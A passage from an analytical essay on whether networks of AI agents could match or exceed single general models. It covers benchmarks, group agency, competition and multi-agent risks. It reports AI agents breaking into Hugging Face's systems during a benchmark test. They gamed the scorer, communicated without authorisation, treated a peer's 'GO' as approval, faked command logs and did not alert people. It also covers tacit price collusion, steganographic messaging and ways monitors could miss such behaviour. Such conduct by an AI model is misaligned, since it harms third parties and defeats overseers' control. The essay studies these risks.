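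Falling prices also have opposing effects. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, and another that puts the average factor at 13. A tenfold fall would reduce the saving in the example from $1,296 a day to about $130 for the same work, which might no longer cover the cost of maintaining a router. But cheap models make it worthwhile to automate tasks that nobody would have paid to automate before. Genewein and colleagues add that some work may always require the best models, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where the defender's model must match the attacker's.

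Routing can improve results as well as reduce costs. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it for correct answers, low cost and respect for users' preferences about tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was about 2.5 times as efficient. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to delegate, but it doesn't support the case for a network of specialists, because the orchestrator's tools included large general models such as GPT-5.

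### How far one general model gets

Tomašev and colleagues cite the limits of single models as a reason to expect a patchwork. They wrote in December 2025 that agents could not complete long tasks, and that most models had a "time horizon" below three hours on software engineering. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model's predicted chance of success is one half.

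The claim was defensible for most models but already out of date for the best ones. That same month, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By April, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, although *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

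METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

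These results count against a patchwork more than they might seem to, because METR's time horizon measures progress on the kind of work that Ngo thought a set of services would handle badly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because many people could easily divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

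Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was much shorter, at 27 minutes, when METR required success 80% of the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate is no evidence of reliable performance, and that success on software tasks is little evidence of general intelligence. METR also makes the second point. Its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

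Records of real work support the sceptics. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged by type of task from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives figures 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI.

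General models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Not all these failures are evidence in favour of specialists. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the best score on ShellBench, a new test of everyday personal tasks, but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three of its attempts. In one task, agents ignored the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. A calendar specialist with less knowledge of family life would hardly do better. In another, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect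 bill payments 40.3% of the time. A narrow program that compared invoice numbers could help a great deal with that task.

The test also showed that the best general model depends partly on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one agent environment and lost to it in another, while one of Meta's models scored 56% in the first and 38.1% in the second. The choice of model generally mattered more than the software, but the results give some support to Tomašev and colleagues' view that scaffolding can turn similar models into agents with different strengths.

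### Where true specialists still lead

Protein structure prediction, AlphaFold's task, remains the best example of a field where specialised systems outperform general models. A language model can explain AlphaFold's result or write the code that runs it, but neither is the same as predicting the structure itself. In chess, a more familiar example, a dedicated engine that searches millions of positions easily beats a language model that plays by producing text.

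In all these tasks, the input and output have a fixed form, success is easy to score, common sense adds almost nothing, and developers have either many solved examples or a simulator that can generate them. Where these conditions hold, a specialist can use all its computing power on one problem and represent it in a suitable form, such as coordinates instead of words. They hold in a good part of science and engineering, but not for most office work.

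A general model doesn't need to match a specialist it can call. Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI to use external engines, such as code interpreters and simulators, for subtasks that require superhuman precision. Models already use such tools, and Marcus thinks much of the recent progress probably came from them rather than from larger models. If he is right, some of the results usually credited to a single general model were produced by a small network with a general model at its centre.

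### Three possible outcomes

If a network contained only specialists, the original argument would apply in full, and all four premises would have to hold. Such a network now looks unlikely. Companies mostly connect general models or their descendants, for the reason given in Barnett's arithmetic.

If general models use specialists as tools, the argument is easier to defend but its conclusion is weaker. Premise 2 has to hold only in fields where a specialist is better than the general model. The argument also depends much less on premises 1 and 4, because the general model can divide the work, choose the tools and improvise when no tool fits. Such a network could be far more capable than the general model alone. For example, it could predict protein structures as accurately as AlphaFold and play chess as well as a chess engine. But its breadth would come from the general model, whose errors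 would affect the whole network, since an excellent specialist is no help if the general model sends it the wrong question.

If the members are many copies of one general model, premise 2 no longer applies. The question is then how much a large number of general systems can do that one can't, which Genewein and colleagues ask about groups of AGIs. As long as the gains come mostly from parallel work, a thousand copies are ideal for METR's thousand separate maths problems but help much less with the debugging task. To meet Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, the copies would have to be very good individually or find a way to divide the work that involves more than giving each one a different prompt.

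The most likely result is a mixture in which copies of a few general models do the varied work, call specialists for exact problems, and leave routine tasks to smaller models derived from the general ones. Researchers could test how much such a network's abilities depend on its structure by replacing its most general member with a weaker model and recording which tasks the network can still complete. If it can still complete nearly all of them, its generality is spread across the members, but if it can complete only a few, it is better described as a general system with good tools.

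## Whether a network has goals of its own

A network could meet even Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence without having goals of its own, much as a power grid has none, whatever people use the electricity for. Or it could be an agent that pursues a goal through all its members, perhaps one its owners never chose. Bostrom's best-known arguments about the dangers of superintelligence concern agents with long-term goals, so whether those arguments apply to a network depends on whether it has such goals.

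### Systems of agents and utility functions

People who discuss AI safety have often assumed that a system of rational agents must itself behave like one rational agent. Drexler calls the case for this idea "extraordinarily weak". The usual standard of rationality comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet a few conditions of consistency, it chooses as though it were maximising its expected utility:

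EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · u(x)

Here a is an action, x is a possible outcome, P(x | a) is the probability of x given a, and u(x) is a number for how much the agent values x. One of the conditions is that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

A group can have inconsistent preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three planning agents vote on where to build a warehouse. From best to worst, one ranks the sites A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself.

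Agents with separate interests can also all end up worse off than necessary. Two delivery services might each pay $1 for priority over the other on a road. If both pay, neither gets ahead and each loses $1, whereas a single agent running both services would have kept the $2. Drexler adds that there is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities. He also notes that conflict between agents can be useful to a client, who may want one to propose a plan and another to criticise it. A client can also take a question to an agent's competitor, and treating the group as a single entity ignores this option.

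These arguments show that a network need not maximise a utility function, but whether it does is a poor guide to whether it has goals. People don't consistently maximise a utility function, and they certainly have goals. A company may have a strategy even if a customer can play two of its departments off against each other. Drexler himself notes that the standard can require very little, since a system that never acts, or acts only once, can't violate it.

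### Tendencies that are not aims

Bostrom expects agents with very different goals to pursue many of the same subgoals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it survives, keeps the goal, becomes more intelligent, develops better technology and acquires resources. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's example, from around 1990, of a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess. Such a machine could have a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

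Drexler replies that this applies only to goals that extend into the future. A translation program finishes its task once it has translated the sentence, so extra computers next year wouldn't help it. Making the program more intelligent doesn't change this, because on Bostrom's own view almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler thinks that essentially all practical tasks have such natural limits, including developing and monitoring other services.

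Drexler accepts that a network would still tend towards the five ends on Bostrom's list. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. People keep software that is useful to them, so useful software survives. Security services protect programs from tampering, competition leads companies to improve their chips and algorithms, and AI systems acquire resources by selling services, or by theft and fraud. All of this already happens in the global economy. Drexler allows that it may be useful to describe an economy or an ecosystem as if it had a will, but he denies that this makes it equivalent to an agent with a will.

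One way to tell a tropism from an aim is to remove the local incentive. If a network buys computers because each purchase is profitable for some member, it should stop when the purchases are no longer profitable. If it continues, and members start taking losses to acquire computers by other means, a tropism is no longer a good explanation.

### Group agency and the discursive dilemma

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) uses a less demanding concept of agency, in which an agent has beliefs about how things are, desires or goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. List argues that firms, courts and states meet these conditions, because social scientists can't explain what these bodies do without attributing goals to them. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's model of a self-interested rational agent better than any human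 being does.

The justification is provisional, since a better theory might not need the group's goals. It also applies only to some groups. A crowd walking down the same street need not be an agent, and the individual intentions of striking workers are enough to explain a strike. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a group needs an organisational structure that can form joint judgments, such as a voting procedure or a protocol for deliberation.

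The discursive dilemma shows why such a procedure can't simply report what most members think. Suppose three AI agents advise a hospital on whether to buy a medical device. The hospital should buy it only if it works and is safe.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict each other. Most agents hold that the device works, most that it is safe, and most that it isn't both. The hospital's network couldn't act sensibly on these results, because a scheduling agent that read the first two would book patients, while a purchasing agent that read the third would refuse to order the device.

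The network could avoid the contradiction by voting only on p and q and deducing the rest. It would then buy the device, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. It could instead vote only on "p and q" and reject the purchase, but it would then have no agreed reason, because most members think the device works and most think it is safe. It could also adopt one agent's judgments, which would make the vote pointless.

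In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) relate the dilemma to a general theorem they proved in 2002. The theorem shows that no procedure can guarantee consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, gives all members equal weight, and decides each proposition in the same way, using only the members' judgments on it. They compare this theorem with older ones about combining preferences, which concern problems like the warehouse vote.

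Majority voting does work if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all at one end. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle and is as consistent as that member. But a network that must handle every possible disagreement has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. Deducing "p and q" from the votes on p and q gives up the last condition, because the group's judgment on "p and q" no longer depends on what members think about it.

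List notes that a group may hold an attitude that no member shares. This can happen in the hospital example if there is a third requirement, r, that the hospital can afford the device. If Agent A doubts only r, Agent B doubts only q, and Agent C doubts only p, each requirement passes by two votes to one. The network then deduces that the hospital should buy the device, although every member thinks it shouldn't.

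A few lines of code can make this deduction, so a detached view isn't enough for agency. The network must also have a goal and act on its judgments over time. A network that remembers accepting p in January and q in February must, to be consistent, accept "p and q" in March, whatever most members now think of the purchase. The longer a network keeps its judgments consistent with its record, the less its members' own opinions explain what it does.

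Philosophers disagree about how to understand groups. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with an evolutionary account, drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, of how individuals synchronise their intentions. AI agents could do something similar if each adopted the same plan. Their individual plans would then explain their joint behaviour, with little need to attribute a further goal to the network.

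### A firm, a market and a thousand copies

Suppose AI agents do every job at a retailer, and an orchestrator allocates the budget to maximise profit. The retailer's accounts and forecasts serve as beliefs, its profit target serves as a goal, and its agents can act on both. It meets List's conditions about as well as an ordinary company does, even if the agent that writes product descriptions has no information about profits. The owners chose the goal, but it is still the firm's in the sense that it explains what the whole firm does and need not appear in the instructions of any agent except the orchestrator.

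The owners could test whether the firm as a whole has a goal by closing its most profitable line of business. If the orchestrator moved money and stock into a new line, at the expense of departments that were meeting their own targets, that would be good evidence of such a goal. If instead the sales agent kept cutting prices to sell more while the purchasing agent kept cutting orders to save money, the departments' separate targets would better explain the firm's behaviour. It would be more worrying if the owners ordered the firm to shut down and it kept trading, because it would then be pursuing profit against the wishes of the people who set the target.

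A market of competing agents has no procedure for forming joint judgments, so it lacks the structure that group agency requires. It can still adapt. When a storm closes a port, prices rise and traders find other routes without anybody planning the whole response. But each trader's own profit explains its part in this, so adaptation alone isn't evidence that the market has a goal. Better evidence would be behaviour that benefits the market but leaves every agent involved worse off, and that no rule, contract or expected repayment explains. For example, competing agents might all turn down profitable trades to keep the exchange stable, though one would still have to rule out an agreement between them. A market that keeps wasting money, as the two delivery services did, is behaving like a set of separate agents.

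Copies of one model are harder to classify. Identical instructions don't guarantee a shared goal, because copies told to "help your user" serve different people, and two of them may compete for the last table in a restaurant. Copies that are all trying to raise the same company's sales do share a goal, but each might have that goal without the network. An experimenter could test this by cutting the links between them. If each copy kept pursuing the same end, the goal would belong to the individual copies. If they turned to unrelated tasks and resumed the common project once reconnected, the goal would depend on the network. A copy that lowered its own score to help another, or took over an unfinished plan that nobody had assigned to it, would also suggest that the network has a goal of its own.

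Whether the goal belongs to the copies or to the network may hardly matter to anyone who gets in the way. The number of copies could also be very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year. If that growth lasted another decade, operators could run ten billion AI instances, more than the number of people alive, for every one they can run today.

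### What competition selects

A tendency can be as powerful as an aim. Suppose two kinds of agent sell the same service, and a default setting that nobody thought much about makes one kind spend its surplus on advertising and extra capacity. If this kind has a market share of x and grows by a factor of g each month, while the other kind grows by a factor of h, its share a month later is

x′ = gx / (gx + h(1 − x))

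If one kind of agent starts with 1% of the market and grows by 10% a month, while the other kind grows by 2%, the first kind will have half the market after about five years and about 99% after ten. An observer would see a network that puts its surplus into growth, although none of the agents has growth as a goal and nobody decided that the network should grow.

Selection needs agents that differ in ways that affect their success, and the successful ones must expand or be copied with those differences intact. AI markets could easily meet these conditions because operators can copy software exactly. But people would do much of the selecting, at least at first. Drexler observes that we can already think of training algorithms as competing for developers' approval, since developers keep some and discard others. Selection by people is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild, and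 it gives them some control over the result. They would lose part of that control if agents came to buy mostly from other agents.

Human choice is an imperfect safeguard because people often choose things that harm them. Drexler sees "enormous scope" for AI systems to please people who make such choices, and notes that developers already use AI to make games more addictive. His report also describes the chatbot XiaoIce, which its developers trained to form supportive emotional relationships with users and to make conversations as long as possible.

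Competition could also produce agents that actually pursue growth, because an agent that can plan for growth will often beat one with a fixed habit of advertising, especially when conditions change. Drexler acknowledges that evolutionary pressure can create powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems, as it did among our ancestors, so he takes seriously the risk that harmful agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally.

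This weakens his own argument that it is essentially circular to claim a diffuse system would take steps to become an agent in order to gain resources. He reasons that a system would already have to be an agent to act for that reason. He is right about a deliberate plan, but selection could turn a system into an agent without one.

Drexler sees no clear boundary between agents and non-agents, or between maximising utility and reacting in ways shaped by "blind evolution". He says that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study, including which designs make systems stable, reliable and transparent, and which kinds of system could start to behave like agents. He also expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, giving researchers plenty of experience with them before the most powerful systems arrive. That experience would help if the early failures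 resembled the later ones, but slow growth in an agent's market share might not look like a failure.

### Which dangers need a unified agent

A plan to seize power by deception needs a unified agent or something very close to one. The network would have to behave well during testing, keep the same goal through thousands of separate tasks, prevent its members from revealing the plan, and act together at the right moment. An open market is badly suited to this, since any participant might profit by exposing the others. An automated firm with a central orchestrator and shared memory and a group of copies of one model with a common long-term goal are both more plausible candidates.

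A single member with such a goal could be enough. Drexler imagines giving a system trained by reinforcement learning full access to the internet, including other AI services, and the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make the bet pay. The services it used wouldn't need to share its goal or have any information about it. Drexler thinks people may well build such money-maximisers deliberately, and that they present particularly difficult problems.

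Many other dangers don't depend on an AI system having a harmful goal. A criminal or a government can use a network's services to attack somebody. Competition can fill a market with addictive products or direct ever more resources to growth. A network can also become practically impossible to switch off, even if it does nothing to resist, because hospitals and food suppliers have come to rely on it.

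Organisations can also cause great harm through carelessness. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry's operating company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap. List suggests that the law might have closed this gap by holding the company itself responsible, since a company has assets and operating permissions to lose.

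He tentatively extends the idea to AI, suggesting that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability. An automated firm could fit this scheme much as an ordinary company does. But a market of agents with many owners has no assets or licence of its own, so courts would have to trace the harm to the people who designed, authorised or operated its parts, even if each had been reasonably careful.

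## Why aligned members do not guarantee an aligned network

A network can harm the people it serves even if every member does exactly what its principal wants. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival shops each let an AI agent choose between a small and a large advertising budget. In each cell, the first number is Shop A's gain and the second is Shop B's.

| | Shop B: small budget | Shop B: large budget |
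|---|---|---|
| Shop A: small budget | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Shop A: large budget | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Shop B's budget is small, Shop A earns 5 with a large budget and 3 with a small one. If Shop B's budget is large, Shop A earns 1 with a large budget and nothing with a small one. Shop A's agent therefore chooses a large budget whatever it expects its rival to do. Shop B's agent reasons the same way, so each shop earns 1 when both could have earned 3 with small budgets.

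Neither agent made a mistake or disobeyed its owner. More intelligent agents would do no better, because predicting the rival more accurately wouldn't change their choice. One owner can't solve the problem alone either, because her shop would earn nothing if she ordered her agent to spend little and her rival didn't do the same.

The result depends on whom the agents are aligned with. Suppose an agent also values the other shop's gains, at a fraction w of the value it places on its own shop's. It prefers a small budget against a rival with a small budget if 3 + 3w is at least 5, so w must be at least two thirds. At that weight it also prefers a small budget against a rival with a large one, so two such agents would escape the dilemma. But few owners would choose an agent that values a competitor's profit so highly, and an owner who did would earn nothing against a rival with an ordinary agent.

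*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures of this kind by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as the two shops' agents did. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete. The paper also names seven factors that can lead to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, difficulty making credible commitments, emergent agency, and security weaknesses.

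### Miscoordination

Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone uses the same side. If a share p of agents follows one convention, the rest follow an incompatible one, and pairs meet at random, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of meetings are between agents with different conventions. This is half of all meetings when the conventions are equally common, and 18% when a tenth of the agents follow the rarer one.

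Hammond and colleagues tested a case of this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described traffic scenes to both copies, which then chose what to do. The trained copies failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

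The design made this result likely, since models trained on opposite rules will act differently. It still matters for networks of specialists, because the training that taught each copy its own country's rules made the two perform much worse together. Testing either copy on its own rules would have missed the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except where agents must act in a split second or communication takes too many resources.

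### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome where at least one party could do better without another doing worse. The result where both shops earn 1 is a conflict, but the result where one earns 5 and the other nothing is not, because any change that helped the second shop would leave the first with less. A network could therefore avoid conflict in this sense and still treat some of its users very badly.

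Shared resources create a similar problem for larger groups. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues put language-model agents in charge of several such resources. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. They decide each month how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit. From a full lake, they can each catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If they each catch 12 tonnes, the stock falls to 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, which is too little for another 60-tonne catch.

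The agents could discuss their plans, but most of the 15 models tested used up the resource. Even the best model kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Newer models may well do better, though better reasoning doesn't guarantee more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often struggled to cooperate, while some ordinary models cooperated consistently. This shouldn't be surprising, because in a single round a selfish agent that reasons correctly will conclude that it gains by contributing nothing.

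### Collusion

Now suppose the two shops' agents set prices. If both charge a high price, each shop earns 3. If one undercuts the other, the undercutter earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both charge a low price, each earns 1. The numbers are the same as before, but now the shops' customers want both agents to charge a low price.

Agents that meet repeatedly can sustain high prices without an agreement. Suppose each charges the high price until the other undercuts it, and the low price from then on. Let δ be the probability of another round. Keeping the price high earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Undercutting earns 5 once and 1 a round afterwards, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as profitable when δ is one half or more. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to address under competition law, which is mostly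 aimed at agreements.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms can discover such strategies. Their pricing programs learned by trial and error in a simulated market and consistently came to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. If one program cut its price, prices were low for a period and then gradually returned to a high level. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a case in which systems can match their specifications perfectly and still make things worse.

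Language models can also collude without being instructed to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit and could see past prices, but couldn't message the other. Their prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on how high they settled. A shop owner could therefore cause collusion by accident with instructions that look harmless.

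Collusion is especially easy in a stable market with two sellers, and new competitors or large customers could disrupt it. However, there is some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, which Hammond and colleagues use as a case study. Economists found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had.

Agents can also collude through messages, including messages hidden in ordinary-looking text (steganography). Collusion can happen outside markets too. *Colosseum* (2026) audits collusion in groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate, where some members could work together at the expense of the group's task.

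### Harm with no identifiable author

Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. Restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Every system achieves its own objective, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get a meal.

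The example is debatable, because a well-aligned agent might refuse to book a table that nobody intends to use. In a more innocent case, the agents of ten households each charge an electric car when power is cheapest. All ten start at midnight, when the price falls, and overload a local transformer that can supply only eight cars. If any one agent had waited, the other nine would still have overloaded it.

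A common test of responsibility is whether the harm would have happened without a particular person's action. Here it would have happened without any single household's action, so by that test none of the ten is responsible. Courts can hold several parties liable together, but they need to establish who took part. That could be difficult in an open network, where an agent may exist for only a few minutes and hire others that its owner has never heard of. It might be fairer to blame the electricity company, which gave every agent the same reason to start at the same moment, but the company didn't choose how the agents would respond.

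### Errors that spread

In a vote, shared errors limit how accurate a group can be. When agents pass information to each other, they can also share errors that began with a single member. Suppose an agent that accepts a false claim repeats it to k others, and each of them accepts it with probability a. Each round then produces, on average,

R = k × a

times as many new believers as the round before. If k is 4 and a is 0.2, R is 0.8, and the error reaches about five agents in total before it dies out. If a is 0.3, R is 1.2, and the error reaches about 32 agents after ten rounds and 225 after twenty. The calculation ignores the fact that some messages go to agents that have already received the claim, which would eventually slow the spread. It does show how a slight increase in the members' willingness to believe each other can have a large effect on the whole network.

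Copying can also make weak evidence look strong, because an agent that can't tell the original source of the messages it receives may count four copies of one report as four independent reports.

### Abilities that no single test reveals

Developers usually test AI models one at a time for dangerous abilities, but a group could have an ability that none of its members has. One member might have the necessary knowledge, another the access to carry out a plan, and a third the persistence to finish it. Hammond and colleagues also describe combinations of models that get past safeguards even though each model is safe by itself.

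Testing every combination isn't practical. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups of two or more, even if no group contains more than one copy of a model and each model's tools and instructions never change. Most of these groups are probably harmless, given how little many teams of models in experiments have gained from working together. But the same experiments found large gains on certain tasks, and evaluators would have to know in advance which combinations to worry about. In an open market, they might not know which models are working together.

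### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can exploit software flaws, and intended the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

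Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), within four hours they had a general way to get the right answers by cheating. They held back because they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help other agents, though METR didn't check these classifications in detail.

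The check didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The agents had found it in a published description of ExploitGym and repeated it to each other, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that none of their work improved their scores. They did correct some other errors. When one agent wrongly predicted the time of the next system reset, others quickly refuted it, because they only had to wait until that time passed. The mistake about the scorer was much harder to correct, since an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. A network can evidently have thousands of exchanges about a false belief without correcting it if no member sees the result of acting on it.

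The incident is also evidence that agents can achieve more together than alone. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information that only the others could use. METR also says that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall, and that the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July.

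The agents were not always well coordinated. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work. So even capable models that communicate constantly can still coordinate poorly.

OpenAI ran all the agents itself, so it was clearly responsible for them. Within the group, however, agents could evade responsibility more easily. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had approved anything.

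The members in this incident weren't aligned, so it isn't an example of aligned members forming a misaligned network. They cheated, and METR found that they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

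The incident is better evidence that a network can make its members' misalignment more harmful. According to OpenAI, the patterns that contributed included agents adopting other agents' goals, cheating, persisting on seemingly impossible tasks and communicating without authorisation. One agent recognised that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." To measure how much difference the network made, researchers could run the same agents on the same tasks without letting them communicate, then compare how many attacked outside systems.

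The incident also bears on whether a network can have a goal of its own. Sacrificing their own scores for a common project is one sign that agents share a goal, but some of these agents thought they had little left to lose. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams, and their tendency to help other agents could have the same origin. Some agents also refused to take part, so not every member acted on whatever goal the group had.

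METR's account has important limitations. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR and OpenAI agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions, which didn't include how the behaviour had arisen in training. The three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called that analysis "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents involved in the attack.

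### Is collusion fragile?

Drexler argues that deceptive collusion among AI systems is fragile, because a single defector can expose it, and that developers can easily disrupt it. Developers can make defection more likely by using systems with different training, knowledge and roles, limiting what the systems remember and whom they can contact, and rewarding them for finding faults in each other's work.

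The argument is strongest when members make independent decisions. If each of 700 participants had an independent 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would is less than one in a thousand. In the Hugging Face incident, METR's search found only three to six agents that even considered alerting people, and none of them tried. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, so their decisions were far from independent. Each may also have had less than a 1% chance of alerting anyone, since the agents had no obvious way to do it and some thought it wasn't their job.

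The agents that refused to join mostly just left. OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, but they didn't tell people about the attack. Drexler's argument depends on defectors that can report what they know and are inclined to do so.

The incident undermines the idea that collusion will break down by itself if enough agents are involved. None of this refutes Drexler, though, who was describing systems designed to prevent collusion. OpenAI's test had little variety, and the isolation failed. Tacit price collusion is a further difficulty, because a defector has no secret plan to reveal. An agent can break the collusion by cutting its price, but the threat of retaliation deters it.

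### Is a network easier to inspect than a single mind?

Supporters of networks can also argue that people can read the members' messages, whereas much of what happens inside a large model is still opaque. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this. METR could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and reconstruct how hundreds of agents had divided the work. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on these tests.

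METR's investigators had the records, but reading them was much harder. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI to analyse them. The AI produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and some of its errors went unnoticed for some time. The investigators also found that agents had faked the recorded output of commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but more sophisticated ones would have been harder to detect.

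Much of the most useful evidence came from the agents' private reasoning rather than their messages. A single agent can produce such a record too, so it isn't an advantage of networks. Even complete and honest records might not reveal a problem in advance. The logs of the ten car-charging agents would show ten sensible decisions, and an inspector would have to add up their demand to see the danger. A network is probably easier to inspect than one opaque model of similar ability if a single owner keeps all the records and somebody studies how the members interact. With many owners, there may be no inspector who has access to all the records.

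### Should cooperation replace alignment as the aim?

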